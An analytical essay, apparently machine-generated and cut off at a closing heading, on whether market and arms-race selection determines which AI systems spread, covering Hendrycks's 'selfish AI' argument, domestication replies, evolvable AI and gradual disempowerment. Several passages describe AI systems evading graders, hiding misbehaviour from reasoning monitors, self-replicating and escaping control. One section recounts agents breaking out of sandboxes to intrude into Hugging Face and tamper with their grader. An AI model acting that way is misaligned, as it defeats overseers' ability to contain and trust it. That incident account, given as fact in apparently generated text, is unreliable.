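# Does competition decide which AI systems are built, and does moral argument make any difference?

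## What a selection account claims, and how it differs from the charge of rationalisation

Companies and states compete to develop artificial intelligence. They also publish moral principles for developing it, such as ethical codes, safety policies and descriptions of how a model ought to behave. People disagree about how much these principles matter. A selection account holds that competition in markets, politics and arms races determines which AI systems people build and which of them spread, regardless of what anyone intends or approves of. The rationalisation thesis adds the claim that the moral frameworks of AI developers and strategists follow from their incentives and do not change what they build.

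A small experiment shows selection acting on AI systems without anyone's reasons playing a part. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues had twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, errors were free but every token of output (roughly, a fragment of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors.

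Accuracy began at 37 per cent in both markets. It rose to 94 per cent in the market where errors cost money and fell to 10 per cent in the one where words cost money. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. In the second market, accuracy had no effect on payment. Working out a sum takes tokens, so prompts that suppressed the working survived (one included "Silence is mandatory"), and both costs and accuracy fell.

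### The three conditions

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) gives the most common statement of what selection requires. It lists three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) compares this with other formulations and proposes two new ones, but the three-part version is enough here.

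In the simulated market, rewording prompts provided variation, copying them provided heredity, and bankruptcy provided differential propagation. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which they removed two agents at random each round, so that no prompt had an advantage. Accuracy in the neutral version drifted from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that part of the rise to 94 per cent may come from a bias in how the model rewrites prompts. The fall to 10 per cent runs against the drift, so selection is the better explanation for it.

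Lewontin's conditions are broad in two ways that matter for AI. They do not specify how traits are inherited, so cultural copying counts as well as genetic inheritance. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, selection can operate on AI systems without developers driving each other out of business. Even in a market growing fast enough for every developer to prosper, the faster-growing kind of system becomes the typical one.

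### Firms that survive without foresight

Economists applied this reasoning to companies long before anyone applied it to AI. Standard theory assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that maximising profit gives a firm no guidance under uncertainty, since each action has a range of possible outcomes. He proposed to explain which firms we see by which ones can survive in the economy, and he began by leaving out foresight and motive. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no traveller changes route.

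The same goes for what employers report about themselves. Alchian imagined a survey in which every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the average ratio of labour to capital will fall even if no firm changes its own.

Alchian accepted that people have purposes. In his fuller model, firms copy what has visibly worked, and they also innovate, sometimes by copying badly. How common a practice becomes then depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. Intentions, including moral ones, obviously influence what people try.

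He also warned against inferring merit from survival. In a calculation he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, and each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So an AI company's long survival is weak evidence about its safety policy, whether strict or lax, until we know how many companies started with that policy.

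In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) described a firm as a set of capabilities and decision rules that it tries to improve, and argued that the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. They compared a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) refined the comparison in *The Firm as an Interactor*. Other people copy the routines, but the firm competes in the market, so whether its routines survive depends on how well the firm does. An AI developer's routines would include how it tests a model before release. A careless testing routine could spread because it came with a popular product, and a good one could disappear because the firm that used it lost money on something unrelated. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter later judged the theory more influential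 in management and technology studies than in economics itself.

How much room competition leaves for conscience depends on slack, which is how far a competitor can depart from the most competitive choice and still survive. Alchian's criterion allows a fair amount of it. A firm needs positive profits, not maximum profits, and it is compared with actual rivals, which may also fall short of the maximum. In the simulated market, with an income of 100 and a fine of 500, an agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy, so any higher accuracy was more than it needed to survive. But the researchers bred new agents only from the most profitable survivors, so an agent that merely broke even would survive without leaving many copies. Likewise, a developer may have enough slack to stay in business while its way of working becomes rare.

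### Levels of selection

The three conditions aren't specific to any kind of thing, so we can look for them in AI at several levels. One level is the training of a single model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so some ways of reasoning become more common and others fade. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about the reward itself. In the toy model, this holds even for reasoning that starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

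Finished models then compete for buyers. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect market forces to drive the design of AI agents, but note that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. Developers also compete, for revenue and investment. States compete too, but the analogy with selection is loose because there are only a couple of hundred of them and they rarely cease to exist. Selection among states must therefore happen mostly through imitation.

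Selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that replicates faster than the normal particle and takes over inside the cell, but a mould with only the mutant particle dies. Similarly, training might favour flattery because human raters reward it, and business customers might then drop the model that flatters. Or a reckless product might win customers until lawsuits put the company that sells it out of business. A claim that competition favours a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of competition.

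### A worked example

Suppose there are two types of AI system. The constrained type carries a safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer, and because of it grows 5 per cent more slowly per round. The unconstrained type starts at 1 per cent of the population. Its odds against the constrained type are then 1 to 99, and each round multiplies those odds by 1/0.95. If s is the handicap, the number of rounds until the two types are level is

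rounds = ln(99) / −ln(1 − s)

This gives about 457 rounds for s = 0.01, 90 for s = 0.05 and 21 for s = 0.20. The takeover is also hard to predict from its early stages. With the 5 per cent handicap, the unconstrained type makes up only about 9 per cent of the population at round 45, half the number of rounds needed to reach parity.

The practical effect depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is one generation of models and there are two generations a year, a 20 per cent handicap takes about a decade to have its effect, and a 1 per cent handicap takes over two centuries. One can therefore accept the logic of selection completely and still think that a small handicap from safety measures does not matter over any period worth planning for.

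A rule can reverse this result. If an inspector catches one unconstrained system in five each round, and a fine halves that system's growth, the unconstrained type grows on average at 0.90 of its former rate, while the constrained type still grows at 0.95 of that rate. Even if the unconstrained type had already reached half the population, it would be back at 1 per cent after about 85 rounds. The rule changes which type grows faster without changing anyone's values.

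The rule works only if an inspector can tell the two types apart. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish well-functioning machines from "mutant" ones that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero.

The example also assumes faithful copying. The Price equation covers the general case. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection (the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by average fitness) and a part due to changes during copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the equation to show that average fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low. If each generation of AI systems differs greatly from the last, a 5 per cent advantage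 may not persist for the 90 rounds the example requires.

### Why a race can leave everyone worse off

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a race that harms everyone in it. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test carefully or to rush. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
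| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had taken care.

This outcome is usually explained by players calculating their best move, but selection can produce it without any calculation, by favouring a trait at every step even as its spread makes the population poorer. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let p be the share who rush. A rusher earns 4 − 3p on average and a careful developer earns 3 − 3p. Rushers always earn exactly 1 more, so they spread. As they do, the average payoff across the whole population, 3 − 2p, falls from 3 to 1.

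Whether a real race has this structure is an empirical question about the payoffs. A fine of 2 for rushing would make care the better choice whatever the other developer does. If a lone rusher would earn only 2, perhaps because haste causes accidents that scare off customers, each developer does best by taking care if the other does, and mainly needs assurance that the other will. Information can help too. Hadfield and Koh cite Tennenholtz's result that programs able to read each other's source code can sustain cooperation even in a single round, and note that records of past conduct let later partners punish cheats.

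### Two theses, not one

The claim that competition decides which AI systems are built is separate from the claim that the ethics is just for show, though it is easy to move from the first to the second. Each claim has a weak form and a strong one.

The weak selection thesis is that competition shifts the mix of AI systems towards traits that help them spread, including some that nobody wanted. The simulated market is an example. The strong selection thesis is that competition determines which systems prevail, so moral views make no lasting difference to the result. Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems is closer to the strong thesis, though he thinks people can still influence the outcome.

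The weak rationalisation thesis is that structural incentives (the rewards and penalties anyone in a given position would face) bias people towards convenient moral views through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. The strong thesis is that these incentives produce the views, and that the views have no effect on what anyone builds.

Even the strong forms can come apart:

| | Moral frameworks only follow incentives | Moral frameworks have some independent force |
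|---|---|---|
| **Competition settles what spreads** | Developers justify whatever pays, and rivals would have displaced them had they done otherwise. | A developer sincerely holds back a product on principle, loses its market to a less scrupulous rival, and changes nothing in the long run. |
| **Competition leaves room for choice** | A protected monopoly could afford to act differently, but its ethics code endorses what its owners wanted anyway. | A developer with slack changes its product because of an argument, and survives. |

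People tend to overlook the top right cell, where the developer is sincere and its principles changed what it built but not which systems spread. In the bottom left cell, complaints about "market pressure" would themselves be part of the rationalisation.

The two theses also need different evidence. A company's ethics suiting its interests does not show that anyone rationalised. Suppose developers sincerely adopt moral frameworks for various reasons, and those whose frameworks are expensive to follow shrink. After some years, the remaining frameworks will fit the incentives fairly well, even though no one distorted an argument to make them fit. Alchian made the same point about firms, whose survivors may seem to have adapted to their environment when it only selected them. To establish rationalisation, we would need to know how particular people came to their views, and especially whether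 those views changed when the incentives changed but the arguments did not.

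## The view that competition will favour AI systems that serve themselves

The best-known selection account of AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

1. Companies and armed forces compete, and their competition puts selection pressure on AI systems.
2. AI systems meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection.
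3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour rather than motive. An organism or a program is selfish if it tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, but the fluke intends nothing by this. Hendrycks thinks an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish an AI system that helps people build smarter but less interpretable AI. A product could do either while obeying its owner completely. So the argument could show that AI systems will gain influence at human expense without showing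 that they will have a drive to survive and dominate.

### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks expects companies to hand over more and more decisions because AI agents will be cheaper and more reliable than employees. In his account, people check the output carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they stop checking and replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, perhaps adding access to a bank account. Companies and countries that refuse fall behind. As evidence that competition already reduces safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later deep learning systems. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas developers cannot fully explain what deep learning systems do, though these perform far better. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weak evidence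 that the systems will be selfish, since an opaque system can still do what its owner wants.

AI systems easily meet the conditions for evolution. Users adapt agents to different jobs, developers copy and imitate earlier systems, and some systems spread more than others. Hendrycks lists traits that would help a system spread, including being useful, but also merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off and acquiring resources. If a company uses one system that is easy to deactivate and another whose removal would disrupt its daily work, it is more likely to still be running the second in five years, whatever its designers intended.

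Hendrycks argues that moral constraints are a handicap in competition. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that may break it when it can avoid getting caught or when the profit exceeds the fine. Even if the second agent obeys the law nearly all the time, it has every option the first has and a few more, so its best option cannot be worse than the first agent's. Over many decisions it should pull ahead, and rivals will copy it.

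That reasoning requires the agent to know when breaking a rule will benefit it, and requires that nobody treat it differently for being willing to break one. A customer might well refuse to trust such an agent with a bank account. Even without suspicious customers, a lineage of agents can die out because its members don't know what the environment will reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with an example in which all copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and keeping a rule. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20 per cent, and copies that chose wrongly leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or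 about 11 per cent. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent keep the rule.

A lineage that always kept the rule would die out too, so the example doesn't justify strict principles in general. It is also harsher than most markets, where a wrong choice rarely wipes out every copy. But in situations where humans never reward breaking the rule, it is best in this model never to break it. An agent that gives the rule a fixed weight, which is close to the kind Hendrycks expects to win, will break it even in those situations once the task is valuable enough, and its lineage will grow more slowly.

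Animals do evolve to help one another, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms might protect humans. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. (Hendrycks's text reverses this inequality, but his point does not depend on it.) AI systems have far more in common with each other than with us, so kin selection would favour those that help each other. Moral insight would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. An AI system that accepted utilitarianism might decide that machines could experience more pleasure than humans in the same space.

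The point about reciprocity applies once AI systems no longer need us. Until then, people decide which systems to buy, copy and switch off. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in April 2023, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that biology and economics are full of formal models of selection, but that Hendrycks offered none, although Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen wanted a model in which people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few try to hire ruthless assistants. In that model, people could also use the kind of contract that gets work out of employees with interests of their own, and could stop investing in AI systems that shirk. Cowen is slightly unfair about the buyers, since usefulness is the first item on Hendrycks's list of traits that spread. But Hendrycks's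 conclusion depends on how usefulness weighs against the harmful traits on the list, and he gives no way to compare them.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich turn the point about human choice into a general reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions are minimal, and a population that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. Godfrey-Smith represents this with "Darwinian spaces" in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, placing each evolving population on several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical animal populations are paradigm cases, while empires, which grow at different rates without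 clearly reproducing, are marginal ones.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is some way from a standard case of natural selection. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large redesigns, whereas organisms accumulate small mutations. People also use some foresight, both in producing new variants and in choosing which to keep. They argue that the choosing matters more, because an intelligent selector changes the outcome even if the variation is random.

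Boudry and Friederich then accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems will evolve, but he predicts that they will be selfish from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's three conditions are met, but they think it is crucial for predicting traits. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has produced meek dogs, because breeders have often killed dogs that attack people or stopped them from reproducing.

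This criticism is right that selection alone does not imply selfishness, so Hendrycks needs a further claim about what selects AI systems. It is less clear what the example of dogs implies about AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic, which it treats as the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, but as an example of a system spreading by seeming useful. The two sides therefore expect the same behaviour but classify it differently.

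Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But they do not think commercial competition must erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive alive, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to early predictions. They acknowledge that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor and is more opaque. On opacity, they respond that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes, although crops sometimes turned poisonous.

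These cases show that competition can reward safety, but not that it usually will. A plane crash is public and kills customers. If an AI system harms someone other than its buyer, or does damage that is hard to trace, the buyer has less reason to switch. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that the result depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability.

Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI would "go feral" if systems began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, they could evolve blindly, and after many generations Boudry and Friederich would expect them to have the drives for survival and dominance that Hendrycks fears. Biologists have not settled on this criterion. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, observe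 that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. House cats, for example, mostly choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich have to call their domestication incomplete. AI systems could similarly depend on human resources without humans fully controlling which of them multiply.

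### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a new version of the warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They write about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Experiments with simple digital organisms show what an ecosystem scenario can produce. In one of them, Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

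The three authors expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms. A mouse that learns to avoid a trap does not pass the lesson on in its genes, but what an AI model learns in training is passed on whenever someone copies the model. Designers, or the system itself, can also make improvements deliberately without waiting for a lucky mutation. Lo and Zhao (2026) compare these mechanisms formally in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. When selection acts only on fixed inherited behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Inherited learning removes this dependence on how common the best behaviour is at the start. Adaptation is faster still when agents can generate and test variants of themselves, provided they learn well enough. But if the test measures the wrong thing, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

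The danger could also arise before AI reaches human-level intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An AI system that copies itself efficiently would be dangerous even if it only consumed resources that people depend on. Attempts to stop it could make matters worse, because any imperfect control selects most strongly for the variants that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

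They worry even about the breeder scenario, because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect whether humans could control the animals' reproduction.

### The dispute in PNAS

Müller and his co-authors also criticised the domestication argument directly. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Quillette published a version in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed letter in July.

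One objection is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and thousands of users and competitors then decide which versions spread. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders, and that varied tastes make it less likely that one type of AI takes over. That reply works where tastes vary, but if nearly all buyers pay for speed, low prices and less need for supervision, many breeders will select for the same traits.

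A second objection is that selection continues after release. A developer may choose a docile model, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to get past filters. Boudry says that this is still selective breeding by humans, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That is right as a point about evolutionary theory, but it offers little comfort, because cigarettes did great harm even though humans controlled their design.

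On cognitive ability, Boudry points out that chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison has limits, since a chess program can act only on a chessboard. Brennan and colleagues describe a test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 with about 1,200 agents, each working on a cybersecurity task in its own isolated environment. The agents found a package registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, though some agents refused or held back. These agents were much harder to contain than a chess program, although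 the account is not a case of feral evolution because it involves no reproduction over generations.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that a system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which it could use to start replicating. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulation before the evidence is complete.

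Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs by judging their outward behaviour, and that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread because the trick works. He says that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

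That last claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where Boudry argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that show it. If developers select against the deception they notice, a model's propagation does depend on whether they notice it, and unnoticed deception goes unpenalised. Brennan and colleagues cite experimental support for this worry. When researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, models under strong enough pressure hid the misbehaviour and continued with it. Dog breeders don't usually face this problem, because dogs are poor at working out what they are being tested for.

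How close AI is to an ecosystem scenario is still disputed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation, not just make plain copies. Its replicators depend on an environment that supplies computing and training, much as a virus depends on a cell, and a lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly stops evolving. The basic conditions for evolution therefore exist in the laboratory, but none of these experiments comes near Boudry's standard of thousands of generations of blind selection in the open. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects that some will escape eventually. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

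### Human buyers in a formal model

A model of roughly the kind Cowen wanted appeared in November 2026. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao assume two kinds of AI instance. Aligned instances spend some of their resources on serving humans, while self-directed instances spend everything on replicating themselves. Humans who benefit from AI can support more of it. If that support goes to AI in general, self-directed lineages share in it without serving humans, and they outcompete the aligned ones.

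Competition can favour aligned AI systems if humans reward alignment specifically. Copies of a model share weights (the numbers it learned in training) and infrastructure, so one fault may disable many of them at once. Alignment slows a system's growth in normal times, but it speeds recovery after a failure if people prefer to restore the systems that served them. When restoration is the only help humans give, selection favours no alignment at all if humans are too poor at telling aligned systems from self-directed ones. The same is true if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves, even when humans can tell the two apart perfectly.

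Both safeguards can weaken. AI systems may invest in their own means of recovery, and as the AI population grows, there is less human help for each system. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people have an incentive to leave the checking to others. In the model, selection may also favour some alignment, but too little to prevent human decline. Cowen was therefore right that human choice can change the result, but it is not enough for AI systems to please humans. People also have to identify the systems that actually serve them, and those systems have to remain dependent on people.

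### Is a market closer to breeding or to the wild?

In one respect, a market is clearly closer to breeding than to blind natural selection, because people pay for the copies. If customers and developers abandon a model, it stops spreading, even if it would "benefit" from continuing. Hendrycks's inference from competition to blind natural selection therefore fails for the present AI industry. This objection does not affect his claims that competition exerts selection pressure and that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution.

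But a market, unlike a breeder, has no plan. A closer comparison is the intermediate case Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and the breed changes without anyone intending it. Buyers of AI systems likewise choose for private reasons, and together their choices can favour traits that none of them wanted. In the simulated market, for example, charging by the token spread prompts that kept models from showing their working. This kind of selection will remove faults that buyers notice and mind, but it will do little about faults that they cannot see or that harm someone else. It may favour those faults if they make a product cheaper or harder to abandon.

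Selection favours selfish traits only under certain conditions, which differ for the two meanings of "selfish". In Hendrycks's broad sense, AI systems are selfish if they gain influence at human expense, and ordinary commerce could produce such systems through flattery, dependence and the gradual removal of oversight. In the narrower sense, selfishness is a drive to survive and dominate. None of these authors gives a good reason to think that customer choice alone would produce that drive, though the case is much stronger for AI systems that reproduce outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that nobody has yet turned the distinction between breeder and ecosystem into something a regulator could measure.

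AI development could also stop resembling breeding by humans without coming to resemble natural selection in the wild. Hendrycks expects AI systems to take over the development of new AI systems, which would leave humans with less influence over the results. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection by intelligent machines would still involve foresight, and so would not be blind. That is a good reply to the prediction of animal-like drives, but it leaves open whose purposes the selection would serve. AI systems would be the breeders in this case, and the comparison with dogs is reassuring only because humans chose which dogs to keep.

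## The view that physics and economic incentives fix the path of AI

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about which traits competition will favour in AI systems. Other writers make the broader claim that competition leaves people unable to decline a technology as useful as AI. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order and form, whatever people choose. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, hold a strong version of it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

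Barnett and colleagues think that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. They argue that AI developers face a false choice between tools that help workers and agents that replace them, because someone will build the agents anyway. In their view, a developer can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

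### From simultaneous invention to full automation

The argument begins with the claim that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the next invention tends to follow quickly, and often more than one person makes it independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

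Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that developed separately as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been isolated from each other for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

People have restricted some technologies, such as nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think this is easy only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. They expect restrictions to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press and still could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to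 restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years.

AI would be an extreme case, since a machine could in principle perform any task, and a country that refused it would fall far behind. Tools that only assist workers would not be enough to keep up, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

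The evidence about invention supports a weaker conclusion than Barnett and colleagues draw from it. The telephone did not depend on one inventor, since Bell and Gray both invented it, but they worked in the same country, under the same patent law and with the same science. We can therefore learn little from their coincidence about whether a different society would have produced the telephone. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out technologies that could have been invented but never were. In most of the failed bans, one government tried to restrict something that people elsewhere were free to use. These bans are good evidence that a single country cannot hold back a valuable technology for long, but weaker evidence that all the main rivals acting together could not.

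### A similar forecast with the opposite verdict

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect many of the same pressures. Like Hendrycks, they think that firms and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. People can lose control in this way even if no AI system seizes power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

They think the result would be a catastrophe. Institutions currently serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly, they argue, because institutions need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people are the economy's main workforce and its main customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers,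 which limits how much harm it can do. If AI does the work, staffs the security forces and spreads the ideas, institutions can neglect people without collapsing. Deliberate action also becomes less effective, because strikers have little leverage over an employer who can replace them with machines.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers teams of people and AI whose output departs from the values that people would express working alone. If these teams are more efficient, they will still get the work, and more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people value.

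Barnett and his co-founders agree that human labour will lose its value. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guessed a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to live, and a two in three chance that they would within 100. But in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become vastly better off even as wages collapse, because they also have income from other sources, such as investments. In their first essay, they predicted cures that would greatly lengthen billions of lives.

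Part of this disagreement is empirical. Barnett expects so much wealth that welfare, dividends, charity and family support could easily provide for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and so have less need to answer to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI tokens, draws the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. It exaggerates when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Those two countries suggest that people with little political power can sometimes live well, though only as long as their rulers choose to share the money.

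The other part is moral. Barnett, replying to a critical post by Kulveit on the forum LessWrong, distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from a peaceful kind in which people hand it over through law and trade. He thinks the peaceful kind is probably good, or at least neutral. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses. The predictions in both essays, even if all correct, would not settle whether human control matters in itself or only as a means to living well.

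Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene. They suggest limits on what AI systems may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more robust democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies have more reason to evade a limit when it sacrifices more value, and a country that acts alone may lose influence to countries that don't. Their optimism therefore depends heavily on international coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for relying on technological determinism themselves, because they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and leave out conflict and opposition. This criticism is fair, but it makes the forecast only less certain, not more comforting, since people might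 resist successfully or might fight and lose.

### The wheel the Aztecs did not use

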